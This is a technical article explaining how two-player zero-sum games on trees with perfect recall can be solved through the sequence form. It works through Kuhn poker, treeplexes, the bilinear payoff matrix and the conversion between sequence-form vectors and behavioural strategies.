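# Solving zero-sum games on trees by reducing them to symmetric matrix games over sequence-form strategies

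## What does it mean to solve a zero-sum game played on a tree?

An extensive-form game is a mathematical model of a contest in which players take turns, often knowing only part of what has happened so far. Poker, auctions and negotiations all fit this model. Game theorists draw the game as a tree. Each branching point is a state of play, each branch is a possible move, and each endpoint (a leaf) gives a payoff for every player. The game is zero-sum if the payoffs at every leaf add up to zero, so in a two-player game one player wins exactly what the other loses. Solving the game means finding a strategy for each player, usually with some randomness, such that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. A very small tree can be solved by hand. For larger trees, much of the difficulty is in choosing how to represent the players' strategies. A good representation turns the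 problem into linear algebra, even for networks of many players who meet in pairs.

### The tree, and what the players can see

The usual small example is a card game from Kuhn's 1950 paper *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, which cut poker down until he could compute every optimal way of playing it. The deck has a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each of the two players antes one chip and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player then checks (passes without betting) or bets one more chip. If she bets, the second player either folds and loses his ante, or calls by matching the bet. If she checks, he may check too, or he may bet, and then she has to fold or call. When nobody folds, the higher card wins.

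So play after the deal can take five courses:

- check, check: the higher card wins 1;
- check, bet, fold: the second player wins 1;
- check, bet, call: the higher card wins 2;
- bet, fold: the first player wins 1;
- bet, call: the higher card wins 2.

There are six ways to deal two cards from three, so the tree has 30 leaves. In *Foundations of extensive-form games*, Farina (2024) treats the dealer as an extra player called chance, who has no interests and picks each deal with probability 1/6. Dice and other outside randomness enter a game tree the same way.

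The tree alone does not show what each player has seen. In Kuhn poker, a first player with the Queen cannot tell whether her opponent has the Jack or the King, so she must act the same way at two different points in the tree. An information set is a set of decision points that the player to move cannot tell apart. The first player has six information sets, one for each card at the start and one for each card after she has checked and faces a bet. The second player also has six, since with each card he may be answering a check or a bet. Each of the twelve contains two points, one for each card the opponent might have.

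The same tree can have different information sets. In one variation Farina considers, the dealer tells the first player her opponent's card, which splits her six information sets into twelve single points. In another, the second player never looks at his own card, so his six sets merge into two, one after a check and one after a bet.

Almost everything that follows depends on perfect recall, which means that a player never forgets earlier information or their own earlier moves. Formally, a player must have made the same sequence of moves to reach any two points in the same one of their information sets, where betting with a Jack and betting with a Queen count as different moves. A game would lack perfect recall if the first player forgot her card between checking and facing a bet. Farina warns that solving a game without perfect recall can become intractable.

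### Plans, payoffs and equilibrium

A pure plan fixes one action at each of a player's information sets. Koller and Pfeffer, in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, compare it to a "how-to-play manual", with entries such as what to do with the highest card after passing and facing a bet. A perfect manual exists for chess, but often not for games with hidden information, because a predictable player gives information away. If the first player bet only with the King, a bet would reveal the King, and the second player would fold any other card.

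A player can randomise in two ways. With a mixed plan, the player chooses a pure plan at random before the game, according to a probability distribution over pure plans. With a behavioural plan, the player randomises at each decision as it comes up, according to a probability distribution over the available actions at each information set. Kuhn proved that under perfect recall, a player can bring about the same probabilities over the leaves with either kind of plan, even though mixed plans can also correlate what the player does in different places.

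Once both players have behavioural plans $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, every leaf has a definite probability. Write $p_0(z)$ for the product of the chance probabilities on the path to leaf $z$, write $p_1(z)$ and $p_2(z)$ for the products of the two players' own action probabilities along it, and let $w(z)$ be the first player's winnings there. Her expected payoff is

$$U(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)=\sum_z p_0(z)\,p_1(z)\,p_2(z)\,w(z),$$

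and in a zero-sum game the second player's is $-U$.

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of plans, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Many algorithms return an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed plans. In general that is a rather weak guarantee, since a game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, and combining one player's plan from one equilibrium with the other player's plan from another may not produce an equilibrium.

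Two-player zero-sum games are much better behaved. The plainest kind is the matrix game, in which one player picks a row of a matrix $A$, the other picks a column at the same time, and the entry in that position is what the column player pays the row player. If they randomise with probability vectors $p$ and $q$, the expected payment is $p^\top A q$. For every such game

$$\max_p \min_q\; p^\top A q \;=\; \min_q \max_p\; p^\top A q .$$

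The common number is the value of the game. The left side is the most the row player can guarantee herself against any opponent, and the right side is the lowest payoff the column player can hold her to. *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (von Stengel, 1999) derives the equality from the duality theory of linear programming, and the same argument shows that a linear programme computes the equilibrium. Linear programming is the maximisation of a linear function under linear constraints. All equilibria have the same value, and any equilibrium plan for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium plan for the other. A player can announce her equilibrium plan in advance without losing anything. Solving a two-player zero-sum game therefore means finding its value and a plan for each player that secures it.

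### The solution of Kuhn poker

The value of Kuhn poker is $-1/18$, so with best play on both sides, the first player loses an average of one chip every eighteen hands. Kuhn thought her disadvantage plausibly came from being forced to take the initiative. Her equilibrium plans form a family with one free parameter $a$, which ranges from 0 to 1/3, while the second player has only one equilibrium plan. The table gives the probability of the aggressive action at each of the twelve information sets.

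| Card | First player bets at the start | First player calls after checking | Second player bets after a check | Second player calls a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | $a$ | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Queen | 0 | $a + 1/3$ | 0 | 1/3 |
| King | $3a$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

It is not hard to check that these plans are in equilibrium, and doing so shows where the fractions come from. Take the second player's plan as given. A first player with the Jack loses 1 on average if she bets, and also loses 1 if she checks and then folds to any bet. With the King she wins 7/6 on average whether she bets or checks. With the Queen she loses 1/3 if she checks, whatever she then does about a bet, whereas betting would lose 1/2. Her three cards are equally likely, so the best she can do is

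$$\tfrac13\left(-1-\tfrac13+\tfrac76\right)=-\tfrac1{18}.$$

Now her plan is fixed, with $a$ above zero. When the second player has the Queen, a bet from her comes from the King three times as often as from the Jack. If he calls, he wins 2 a quarter of the time and loses 2 the rest of the time, so he loses 1 on average, the same as if he folds. The factor of three in $3a$ therefore makes him indifferent between calling and folding. The $a+1/3$ makes him indifferent between bluffing and giving up when he has the Jack and she has checked, since he loses 1 on average either way. With the Queen he does no better by betting after a check than by checking, provided $a$ is at most 1/3. His other choices are obvious, such as calling with the King. (At $a=0$ she never bets at the start, and his plan is still a best reply.) So he cannot push her average payoff below $-1/18$ either.

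Bluffing with the worst card and holding back with the best one both follow from the arithmetic here, without any appeal to psychology. The second player's only equilibrium plan uses probabilities of 1/3, so no pair of pure plans can be an equilibrium. This depends on the size of the bet, which Kuhn also varied. When the bet is twice the ante, the game has an equilibrium in pure plans, with value 0.

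The family in the table contains all the equilibria, as *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) also notes. An algorithm that solves the game normally returns only one of them, and which one depends on the algorithm. In *The Curvature Shadow*, Leal (2026) ran a learning method called Regularized Nash Dynamics on Kuhn poker. It settled at $a \approx 0.180$ with one setting of its parameters and at slightly different points with others. Every equilibrium in the family secures the value of the game.

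### Why listing the plans fails

The definitions above suggest solving the tree game as a matrix game, with a row for each pure plan of the first player, a column for each pure plan of the second player, and the expected payoffs as entries. This matrix is the normal form of the tree game. The method is correct, but the matrix can be too large to solve in practice.

In Kuhn poker, each player has six information sets with two actions at each, and therefore $2^6 = 64$ pure plans. The matrix has 4,096 entries, while the tree has 30 leaves. Kroer (2022) points out in *Lecture Note 6* that, in general, a player with $d$ decision points and $A$ actions at each has $A^d$ pure plans, so the exponent grows with the tree.

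Some of these plans differ only in instructions that never come into play. A first player who opens with a bet never gets to answer one, so she has three options for each card (bet, check and fold, check and call), and Kuhn counted $3^3=27$ plans for her. The second player keeps all 64. His information sets are what von Stengel calls parallel, because they differ in the card he receives and the move he observes, and no earlier move of his own rules any of them out. A plan has to specify an action at every one of them, so the number of plans is the product of the numbers of actions at each.

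As the deck grows, the number of pure plans grows much faster than the tree. With the same rules and $n$ cards, the tree has $5n(n-1)$ leaves and the second player has $4^n$ pure plans. For 52 cards of distinct rank, that is 13,260 leaves, a trivial amount of data, and about $2\times10^{31}$ plans. Leduc poker, a somewhat larger research game with two betting rounds, has 5,520 leaves and 936 information sets, according to the size table in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025). At least one of its two players has 468 or more of those sets, and so has more than $10^{140}$ pure plans before any trimming.

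Some methods use the normal form without writing it out. Von Stengel describes Robert Wilson's 1972 method, which stores only the pure plans in use and generates new ones from the tree as needed. Farina adds that the long-held belief that the normal form is computationally hopeless was wrong in at least one respect, because one can simulate a certain learning algorithm on it exactly, in time polynomial in the size of the tree. These methods work by exploiting the tree behind the matrix, and it remains impractical to give the matrix itself to a linear programming solver.

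The normal form is also redundant. After discarding inferior plans, Kuhn was left with a matrix of eight rows and four columns. He found twelve basic optimal mixed plans for the first player, and averaging these gives all the others. When he translated them into behavioural probabilities, the five-dimensional set of solutions reduced to the single parameter $a$. The other four dimensions corresponded to different mixtures of plans that produce the same behaviour. Nash preferred "behavior parameters" for the same reason when he analysed a three-player poker game.

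### Why behavioural probabilities are awkward

A behavioural plan for Kuhn poker consists of six numbers, and in general its length grows in proportion to the number of actions at the player's information sets. So it would seem sensible to look for an equilibrium directly in these numbers instead of using pure plans.

The obstacle is the factor $p_1(z)$ in the payoff formula. When a player moves more than once on the way to a leaf, the probability of that leaf contains a product of her own variables. Suppose the first player has the King, and let $b$ be her probability of betting and $c$ her probability of calling after a check. Suppose also that her opponent plays badly, folding to every bet and betting after every check. She wins 1 by betting, wins 2 by checking and calling, and loses 1 by checking and folding. Her expected payoff with this card is

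$$b+(1-b)\bigl(2c-(1-c)\bigr)=b+(1-b)(3c-1),$$

which contains the product $bc$.

This makes the payoff neither convex nor concave in her plan, even with the opponent's plan held fixed. Suppose one plan always bets, with an unused instruction to fold after checking ($b=1$, $c=0$), and another always checks and calls ($b=0$, $c=1$). They earn 1 and 2, so a player who flips a fair coin between them earns 3/2 on average. But the plan halfway between them in these variables, $b=c=1/2$, earns only 3/4, because a quarter of the time it checks and then folds the best card in the deck, which neither original plan ever does. The same midpoint also lies halfway between always checking and folding, which earns $-1$, and always betting with $c=1$, which earns 1. Its payoff of 3/4 is above their average of 0.

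An algorithm that improves a plan by small steps can get stuck on such a surface. At $b=1$, $c=0$ the player earns 1. Lowering $b$ slightly reduces her payoff, even if she also raises $c$ slightly, because she would sometimes check and fold. Raising $c$ alone changes nothing, because she never checks. Yet she could earn 2 by switching to $b=0$, $c=1$. If the opponent's plan is fixed, she can find this better plan by working backwards from the end of the tree, choosing $c$ first and then $b$. In an equilibrium problem, the opponent's plan is also unknown. The minimax equation and its linear programme, in the form used for matrix games, require a payoff that is linear in each player's variables, and this payoff is not.

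The behavioural plan $b=1/2$, $c=1$ reproduces the coin flip, because the player always calls after checking. The average was wrong because it gave the unused instruction to fold the same weight as an instruction the player follows.

In the normal form, the expected payoff is linear in each player's mixed plan, but the size of the form grows exponentially with the tree. The behavioural form is small, but its expected payoff can multiply together several of the same player's move probabilities, so it is not generally linear in that player's plan. The problem is to describe a player's plans in a way that grows only in proportion to the tree and keeps the expected payoff linear when the other player's plan is fixed. The sequence form does this for players with perfect recall.

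## How can all of a player's plans be described by a few linear equations?

The sequence form takes the products of a player's own action probabilities, which made the payoff nonlinear, and treats each one as a variable in its own right. Take the earlier example of a first player who holds the King against an opponent who folds to every bet and bets after every check. Instead of a probability of betting and a probability of calling, let her choose three weights: $x_{\text{bet}}$ for betting, $x_{\text{check-fold}}$ for checking and then folding, and $x_{\text{check-call}}$ for checking and then calling. Her expected payoff with the King is

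$$x_{\text{bet}}+2\,x_{\text{check-call}}-x_{\text{check-fold}},$$

which is linear. A fair coin flip between always betting and always checking and calling is now just the midpoint of two vectors, and it earns 3/2, as it should. In his lecture slides, von Stengel, in *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, presents the whole construction as a change of variables of this kind.

The new variables depend on each other, since a player cannot check and call more often than she checks. If the player has perfect recall, linear equations can express every such dependence.

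### Sequences and their weights

A sequence is the list of actions a player takes on the way to a point in the tree, leaving out moves by the opponent and by chance. As before, the same move made with different cards counts as different actions. At the start of the game, the player's sequence is the empty sequence, written $\varnothing$.

In Kuhn poker the first player has four sequences for each of the three cards: check, bet, check then fold, and check then call. With the empty sequence, that makes 13. The second player acts only once in a hand, so each of his non-empty sequences is a single action. For each card he can check or bet after a check, and fold or call after a bet, so he also has 13 sequences.

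A sequence-form vector $x$ has one entry for each sequence, equal to the product of the player's own action probabilities along it. The empty sequence has no actions, and the empty product is 1, so $x_\varnothing=1$. If the player uses a mixed plan instead of a behavioural one, each entry is the total probability of the pure plans that prescribe every action in the sequence.

Now take an information set $h$, and write $\sigma_h$ for the sequence that leads the player there. The probabilities of her actions at $h$ sum to 1. Multiplying them all by $x_{\sigma_h}$ gives

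$$\sum_{a} x_{\sigma_h a}=x_{\sigma_h},$$

where $\sigma_h a$ is the sequence $\sigma_h$ followed by action $a$. There is one such equation for every information set. Together with $x_\varnothing=1$ and $x\ge 0$, these are all the conditions a player's vector has to satisfy. von Stengel gives the proof in his 1999 survey. Every pure plan satisfies the equations, and since they are linear, so does every mixture of pure plans. In the other direction, any non-negative solution comes from some behavioural plan, whose action probabilities are the ratios $x_{\sigma_h a}/x_{\sigma_h}$ wherever the denominator is positive.

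The description is short because each non-empty sequence is determined by its last action. The number of sequences is therefore one more than the total number of actions at the player's information sets, and never exceeds the number of nodes in the tree. In the 52-card version of Kuhn poker, the second player has about $2\times10^{31}$ pure plans but only 209 sequences and 105 equations. Leduc poker has 936 information sets, and the two players together need 938 equations.

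### The equations for Kuhn poker

For the first player the conditions are $x_\varnothing=1$ and, for each card $c$,

$$x_{c,\text{check}}+x_{c,\text{bet}}=x_\varnothing,\qquad x_{c,\text{check-fold}}+x_{c,\text{check-call}}=x_{c,\text{check}}.$$

That is seven equations in 13 variables. In matrix form they read $Ex=e$ with $x\ge0$. If the columns of $E$ start with the empty sequence and continue with check, bet, check-fold and check-call for the Jack, then the Queen, then the King, the matrix repeats the same small block $B$ for each card:

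$$E=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\d&B&0&0\\d&0&B&0\\d&0&0&B\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\-1&0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad d=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad e=(1,0,0,0,0,0,0)^\top.$$

The two rows of $B$ are one card's two equations, and $d$ connects the first of them to the empty sequence. Each 0 in $E$ stands for a block of zeros. Only 19 of the 91 entries of $E$ are nonzero. Each sequence contributes a single $1$, in the row of the information set where its last action occurs (the empty sequence has the top row to itself). Each information set contributes a single $-1$, in the column of the sequence leading to it.

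The second player's equations are simpler. He has never moved before reaching any of his six information sets, so the weights at each set sum to $y_\varnothing=1$. His system is $Fy=f$, again with seven rows and 13 columns. With more than two players, player $u$'s system is $E_ux_u=e_u$, $x_u\ge0$.

The first player's equilibrium plans, with the same parameter $a$ as before, look like this as sequence-form vectors (leaving out $x_\varnothing=1$).

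| Card | Check | Bet | Check, then fold | Check, then call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | $1-a$ | $a$ | $1-a$ | 0 |
| Queen | 1 | 0 | $2/3-a$ | $1/3+a$ |
| King | $1-3a$ | $3a$ | 0 | $1-3a$ |

Every entry is linear in $a$, so the family is a line segment. At $a=1/3$ the King's row becomes $0,1,0,0$. The behavioural plan still includes an instruction to call after checking with the King, but she never checks with the King, so the vector does not record that instruction.

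*Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games* (Farina, 2023) describes sequence-form strategies as "probability flows". One unit enters at the start, and at each information set the incoming amount divides among the actions. When the player observes something, the flow is copied in full to each possible observation instead of dividing. The Jack, the Queen and the King therefore each receive a whole unit in the equations above. The player's vector contains only her own probabilities, so it leaves out the dealer's 1/3 chance of dealing her a given card. This is also why the entries do not sum to 1. If the first player always checks and then folds, seven of her 13 entries equal 1, including the one for the empty sequence.

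### Where perfect recall comes in

The right-hand side of the equation for an information set is the weight of the sequence of the player's own actions leading there. This weight is well defined only if the same sequence leads to every point in the set, which perfect recall guarantees.

Suppose the first player forgets her card between checking and facing a bet. The three information sets at which she faces a bet merge into one, and three different sequences now lead to it: check with the Jack, check with the Queen and check with the King. She can use only one probability of calling, $q$, whatever her card was. So the weights have to satisfy

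$$x_{c,\text{check-call}}=q\,x_{c,\text{check}}\quad\text{for all three cards } c.$$

Here $q$ is unknown, so the condition again contains a product of two variables. Eliminating $q$ still leaves quadratic equations such as $x_{J,\text{check-call}}\,x_{K,\text{check}}=x_{K,\text{check-call}}\,x_{J,\text{check}}$.

The vectors that satisfy these conditions do not form a convex set. Suppose that in one plan the player checks with the Jack, bets with the King and calls any bet, and in another she bets with the Jack, checks with the King and folds to any bet. In the average of their vectors, she always calls after checking with the Jack and always folds after checking with the King. She cannot do this with a behavioural plan if she has forgotten her card, but she can with a mixed plan, by tossing a coin before the game to choose between the two plans and remembering the result. So without perfect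 recall, mixed and behavioural plans are no longer equivalent.

Koller and Megiddo (1992) showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee herself a given payoff. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. They also found that she may need irrational probabilities to guarantee her best payoff. A linear programme with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution always has a rational one, so no such programme could describe her problem in terms of these probabilities.

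### The corners are the pure plans

The solutions of $Ex=e$, $x\ge0$ form a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. Its vertices, or corners, are the points that do not lie strictly between two other points of the region. The vertices correspond to the player's pure plans, and plans share a vertex if they differ only at information sets that the player's own earlier moves prevent her from reaching.

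A pure plan gives a vector of zeros and ones, and every vector in the polytope has entries between 0 and 1. The pure plan's vector can therefore be the average of two vectors in the polytope only if both are equal to it, so it is a corner.

For the other half, take a vector $x$ with some entry strictly between 0 and 1. At some information set $h$ that the player's own moves can reach, she gives positive probability to at least two actions. For each of these actions, build a new vector in which she takes that action for certain at $h$ and otherwise plays as before. In this vector, the entries for sequences that continue through the other actions at $h$ become zero, and those for sequences through the chosen action are scaled up so that the equations still hold. The average of the new vectors, weighted by the original action probabilities at $h$, is $x$, so $x$ lies between other points of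 the polytope and is not a corner.

For each card in Kuhn poker, the first player's weights for betting, checking then folding, and checking then calling are non-negative and sum to 1, so their possible values form a triangle. These three weights determine the weight for checking. With three cards, her polytope is a product of three triangles, which has six dimensions, nine flat sides and $3^3=27$ corners, one for each of the plans Kuhn counted. The second player makes six independent choices between two actions, so his polytope is a six-dimensional cube with 12 flat sides and 64 corners, one for each of his pure plans.

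A cube illustrates the general case. An $n$-dimensional cube has $2^n$ corners but only $2n$ sides, so describing it by inequalities is much shorter than listing its corners. The normal form lists the corners and assigns a probability to each. For the second player in Kuhn poker, this gives a 63-dimensional set of mixed plans, while the sequence form needs only six dimensions.

Converting mixed plans to sequence form loses no strategically relevant information. Von Stengel proves in his survey that two mixed plans have the same sequence-form vector exactly when they give the same probability to every node of the tree, whatever the opponent does. This removes the redundancy that Kuhn found among his optimal mixtures.

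### Building the polytope from simplices

The equations describe the polytope all at once. One can also assemble it piece by piece, following the order of the player's decisions, and the result is a treeplex. The basic piece is the simplex $\Delta_m$, the set of non-negative vectors with $m$ entries that sum to 1. It is the set of probability distributions over $m$ actions. Kroer, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2017), in *Theoretical and Practical Advances on Smoothing for Extensive-Form Games*, use a recursive definition with these rules:

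1. Every simplex $\Delta_m$ is a treeplex.
2. If $Q_1,\dots,Q_k$ are treeplexes, so is their Cartesian product $Q_1\times\cdots\times Q_k$, which contains every way of choosing one vector from each.
3. If $P$ and $Q$ are treeplexes and $u_l$ is one of the entries of a vector $u$ in $P$, then the set of all pairs $(u,q)$ with $u\in P$ and $q\in u_l\cdot Q$ is a treeplex. This operation is branching. (The full rule allows several treeplexes to branch off $P$ at once.)

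The notation $u_l\cdot Q$ means that every vector in $Q$ gets multiplied by the number $u_l$. If $u_l=0$, only the zero vector is left.

To build the first player's treeplex in Kuhn poker, start with a single card. The choice between checking and betting is a simplex $\Delta_2$, and so is the choice between folding and calling. The second choice comes up only after a check, so it branches off the weight for checking:

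$$T=\{(u_{\text{check}},u_{\text{bet}},q_{\text{fold}},q_{\text{call}}) : u\in\Delta_2,\; q\in u_{\text{check}}\cdot\Delta_2\}.$$

This is the triangle from before, sitting in four-dimensional space. The player needs a plan for each of the three cards, and her plan for one card puts no restriction on her plan for another. So the three copies combine by Cartesian product, and with the entry for the empty sequence in front, her whole treeplex is

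$$X=\{1\}\times T\times T\times T.$$

The second player's is $Y=\{1\}\times\Delta_2\times\cdots\times\Delta_2$, with six simplices and no branching.

Branching thus represents what the player's own action leads to, and the product represents the different things she might observe. Larger games alternate between the two. After a bet in Leduc poker, for example, a player may see any of several public cards and face a new decision for each, so the weight of that bet scales a product of treeplexes. Chakrabarti, Diakonikolas and Kroer (2023) write the recursion in this alternating form in *Block-Coordinate Methods and Restarting for Solving Extensive-Form Games*. They point out that changing one decision rescales every variable after it, so an algorithm cannot simply adjust one block of the vector and leave the rest alone, as it could if the polytope were a plain product of simplices.

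Papers differ on whether the vector includes an entry for the empty sequence. Chakrabarti and colleagues include it, as a 1 at the front. *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2017) leaves it out and treats the weight before a first decision as 1. Without it, the first player in Kuhn poker has 12 variables and six equations, and the right-hand side $e$ has three ones instead of a single one at the top. The polytope is otherwise the same.

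### The payoff becomes a matrix product

In the payoff formula, the first player's product $p_1(z)$ is the entry of $x$ for her sequence at leaf $z$, and $p_2(z)$ is the matching entry of $y$. So the sum over leaves becomes

$$U=x^\top A y,\qquad A_{\sigma\tau}=\sum_{z}p_0(z)\,w(z),$$

where the sum in $A_{\sigma\tau}$ runs over the leaves that the first player reaches by sequence $\sigma$ and the second by sequence $\tau$. As before, $p_0(z)$ is the product of the chance probabilities and $w(z)$ is the first player's winnings. If no leaf matches a pair of sequences, its entry is zero.

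In Kuhn poker, suppose the first player has the King and the second has the Queen. If she bets and he calls, she wins 2. This deal has probability 1/6, so the entry of $A$ for these two sequences is $2\times\frac16=\frac13$. For any deal, let $s=1$ if the first player has the higher card and $s=-1$ otherwise. That deal's part of $A$ is 1/6 times the following table.

| First player's sequence | He checks after a check | He bets after a check | He folds to a bet | He calls a bet |
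|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | $s$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet | 0 | 0 | 1 | $2s$ |
| Check, then fold | 0 | $-1$ | 0 | 0 |
| Check, then call | 0 | $2s$ | 0 | 0 |

Each of the six possible deals gives a block with five nonzero entries, one for each way play can go after the deal. That makes 30 nonzero entries, the same as the number of leaves. The rest of the 13 by 13 matrix is zero, including the row and column of the empty sequence and the blocks in which both players would hold the same card.

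As a check, we can insert the equilibrium vectors with $a=1/3$. Before multiplying by $1/6$, the six blocks contribute $-2/3$ for Jack against Queen, $-4/3$ for Jack against King, $1$ for Queen against Jack, $-5/3$ for Queen against King, $1$ for King against Jack and $4/3$ for King against Queen. Their sum is $-1/3$, and multiplying by $1/6$ gives $-1/18$, the value of the game.

Two leaves share an entry of $A$ if they differ only in a chance move that neither player sees. This happens in the variation where the second player never looks at his card. He then has only five sequences, and each entry combines two deals. The entry for betting with the King and getting called is $\frac13+\frac13=\frac23$. For the Queen it is zero, because the first player's win against the Jack and loss against the King cancel. So $A$ can have fewer nonzero entries than the tree has leaves, but never more.

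If the second player's vector $y$ is fixed, $Ay$ is a vector of coefficients, one for each of the first player's sequences, and her payoff is linear in $x$. The same holds with the roles exchanged. The payoff therefore has the same bilinear form as in a matrix game, with polytopes in place of the sets of probability vectors. An ordinary matrix game is the special case in which each player has a single information set. If we drop the redundant empty sequence, $E$ is then a single row of ones and $e=1$. The minimax equation and the linear programme for finding an equilibrium both carry over to the more general setting.

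### A variant that uses states and leaves

In *Fast Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Ascent in Network Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games* (Piliouras, Sim and colleagues, 2022), a player's vector has an entry for each point where that player moves and for each leaf, instead of for each sequence. Each entry is still the product of the player's own action probabilities on the path to that point or leaf.

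Their constraints correspond to the ones above. The entry is 1 at every point where the player moves for the first time. Two points must have the same entry if the player's last action before each was the same action at the same information set, so all points that share a sequence have the same entry. At each of the player's decision points, the entries that follow the different actions must sum to the entry at the point itself. For the first player in Kuhn poker, this gives 42 entries, 12 for her decision points and 30 for the leaves, although 13 would be enough.

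In exchange, the payoff matrix is simple. Both players' vectors have an entry for every leaf, so the matrix needs a nonzero entry only where the row and column belong to the same leaf. For Kuhn poker, the matrix is 42 by 42 with 30 nonzero entries, and one can fill it in without working out which sequences lead to which leaf.

The published version of this matrix needs a correction. In the paper's first lemma, the entry for leaf $z$ is the player's payoff at $z$. The paper's definition of the expected payoff includes the chance probabilities, but neither this matrix nor the players' vectors contain them. The entry should therefore be the payoff times $p_0(z)$, which gives the right expected payoff and keeps it bilinear. In Kuhn poker the error would not affect the equilibria, because every deal has probability 1/6 and the formula only makes payoffs six times too large, giving a value of $-1/3$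 instead of $-1/18$. If some deals were likelier than others, the uncorrected matrix would weight them equally and describe a different game.

### Where the idea came from

Several people discovered the sequence form independently. In 1953, Charnes studied zero-sum matrix games in which linear constraints restrict the players' vectors. Romanovsky's *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game* (1962), a three-page note in a Soviet journal, reduced tree games with perfect recall to games of this kind. According to von Stengel's survey, this construction is equivalent to the sequence form, and Romanovsky was the first to prove that a linear programme solves the resulting game. Yanovskaya weakened the assumption of perfect recall in 1970. English-speaking researchers overlooked Romanovsky's and Yanovskaya's papers until the 1990s.

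In 1988, Reinhard Selten defined strategy spaces and payoffs in terms of sequences. He used the resulting linearity for theoretical purposes, not for computation.

In a 1992 paper that also contains the hardness results for imperfect recall, Koller and Megiddo gave a method for solving two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall in time polynomial in the size of the tree. It was the first such method apart from Romanovsky's. They described one player by the weights of sequences and the linear equations above, but kept pure plans for the other player. Their linear programme therefore had few variables but possibly exponentially many inequalities, one for each of the other player's pure plans. They solved it with the ellipsoid method, a linear programming technique that needs only a way to find a violated inequality if one exists, which they could do using the tree.

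*Fast algorithms for finding randomized strategies in game trees* (Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel, 1994) used sequences for both players. This removed the exponentially long list of inequalities, so standard linear programming software could solve the game. The paper also covered two-player games that are not zero-sum, which lead to a somewhat harder kind of problem of the same small size. *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* (von Stengel, 1996) is the usual reference for the sequence form, and presents it as a general description of games with perfect recall, an alternative to the normal form.

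The treeplex came later, from work on games too large for standard linear programming software. In *Smoothing techniques for computing Nash equilibria of sequential games* (2008), Hoda and colleagues used gradient methods, which improve an approximate solution step by step and need far less memory. These methods require a measure of distance suited to the shape of the polytope. The treeplex's recursive definition let the researchers build one for the whole treeplex from simple functions on the individual simplices. They used it to compute approximate equilibria for games four orders of magnitude larger than conventional approaches could handle.

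## How is a behavioural plan built from a sequence-form vector?

An algorithm that works in sequence form returns a vector of weights, but a player in the middle of a hand needs a probability for each available action. To get it, she divides the weight of the sequence ending in that action by the weight of the sequence leading up to it. If she has checked with the Queen and now faces a bet, her probability of calling is the weight of "check, then call" divided by the weight of "check". Conversely, multiplying her action probabilities along a sequence gives its weight. Both conversions are quick, and the only complication is a zero divisor.

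### The two conversions

Write $\beta(a)$ for the probability of action $a$ in a behavioural plan. As before, $\sigma_h$ is the player's sequence leading to information set $h$.

To turn a plan into a vector, go down the tree:

1. Set $x_\varnothing=1$.
2. Take the player's information sets in order, so that each one comes after any earlier information set of hers on the way to it.
3. At each information set $h$, set $x_{\sigma_h a}=x_{\sigma_h}\,\beta(a)$ for every action $a$.

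To turn a vector into a plan, take the information sets in any order and set

$$\beta(a)=\frac{x_{\sigma_h a}}{x_{\sigma_h}}\quad\text{if } x_{\sigma_h}>0,$$

and choose any probability distribution over the actions at $h$ if $x_{\sigma_h}=0$.

In his lecture slides, Farina works through the multiplication for the first player in Kuhn poker. When she holds a certain card, she checks with probability 0.75. If she then faces a bet, she folds with probability 0.1 and calls with probability 0.9. The weights are 0.75 for checking, 0.075 for checking and folding, and 0.675 for checking and calling. Dividing 0.675 by 0.75 recovers the calling probability of 0.9.

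Each conversion needs one multiplication or division per action. The player also has to know her own last action before each information set, which she can find in a single walk through the tree. So the running time is proportional to the size of the tree, which is a tighter bound than the polynomial one that Piliouras and colleagues state. In Kuhn poker with 52 cards, the first player needs 208 multiplications or divisions.

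The player does not have to convert the whole vector before she plays. Von Stengel presents the quotient as a rule for playing: when the player reaches a decision, she divides the weight of each sequence she could continue with by the weight of the sequence she has already played.

### Why the quotients form a valid plan

Suppose $x$ satisfies the sequence-form constraints $Ex=e$, $x\ge0$. At an information set $h$ with $x_{\sigma_h}>0$, the quotients $x_{\sigma_h a}/x_{\sigma_h}$ are non-negative because the weights are. Dividing the equation for $h$, $\sum_a x_{\sigma_h a}=x_{\sigma_h}$, by $x_{\sigma_h}$ shows that they sum to 1.

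A behavioural plan must also use the same probabilities at every point of an information set. Under perfect recall, the same sequence $\sigma_h$ leads to every point in the set, so the quotient has the same numerator and denominator at each one.

In the variant with a separate entry for each decision point and leaf, we must also check that the ratios defining the plan are the same at every point of an information set. The proof by Piliouras and colleagues checks only that the numerators agree. The denominators agree too, because under perfect recall the constraints give all points of an information set equal entries.

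It remains to show that the plan earns the same payoff as the vector. Take any sequence of actions $a_1,\dots,a_k$, and let $x_j$ be the weight of its first $j$ actions, with $x_0=1$. If none of $x_0,\dots,x_{k-1}$ is zero, the product of the quotients telescopes:

$$\beta(a_1)\beta(a_2)\cdots\beta(a_k)=\frac{x_1}{x_0}\cdot\frac{x_2}{x_1}\cdots\frac{x_k}{x_{k-1}}=x_k .$$

If one of these weights is zero, let $x_j$ be the first. Then $\beta(a_j)=x_j/x_{j-1}=0$, so the product is zero. When a sequence has weight zero, the non-negative weights of its one-action extensions at each information set sum to zero, so they are all zero. Repeating this step from $x_j$ gives $x_k=0$. So the product equals $x_k$, whatever probabilities the player chose for the actions after $a_j$.

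Therefore the plan and the vector assign the same number to the player's own part of the path to every leaf. Her expected payoff depends on her plan only through these numbers, so the plan and the vector give the same expected payoff against any given opponent strategy.

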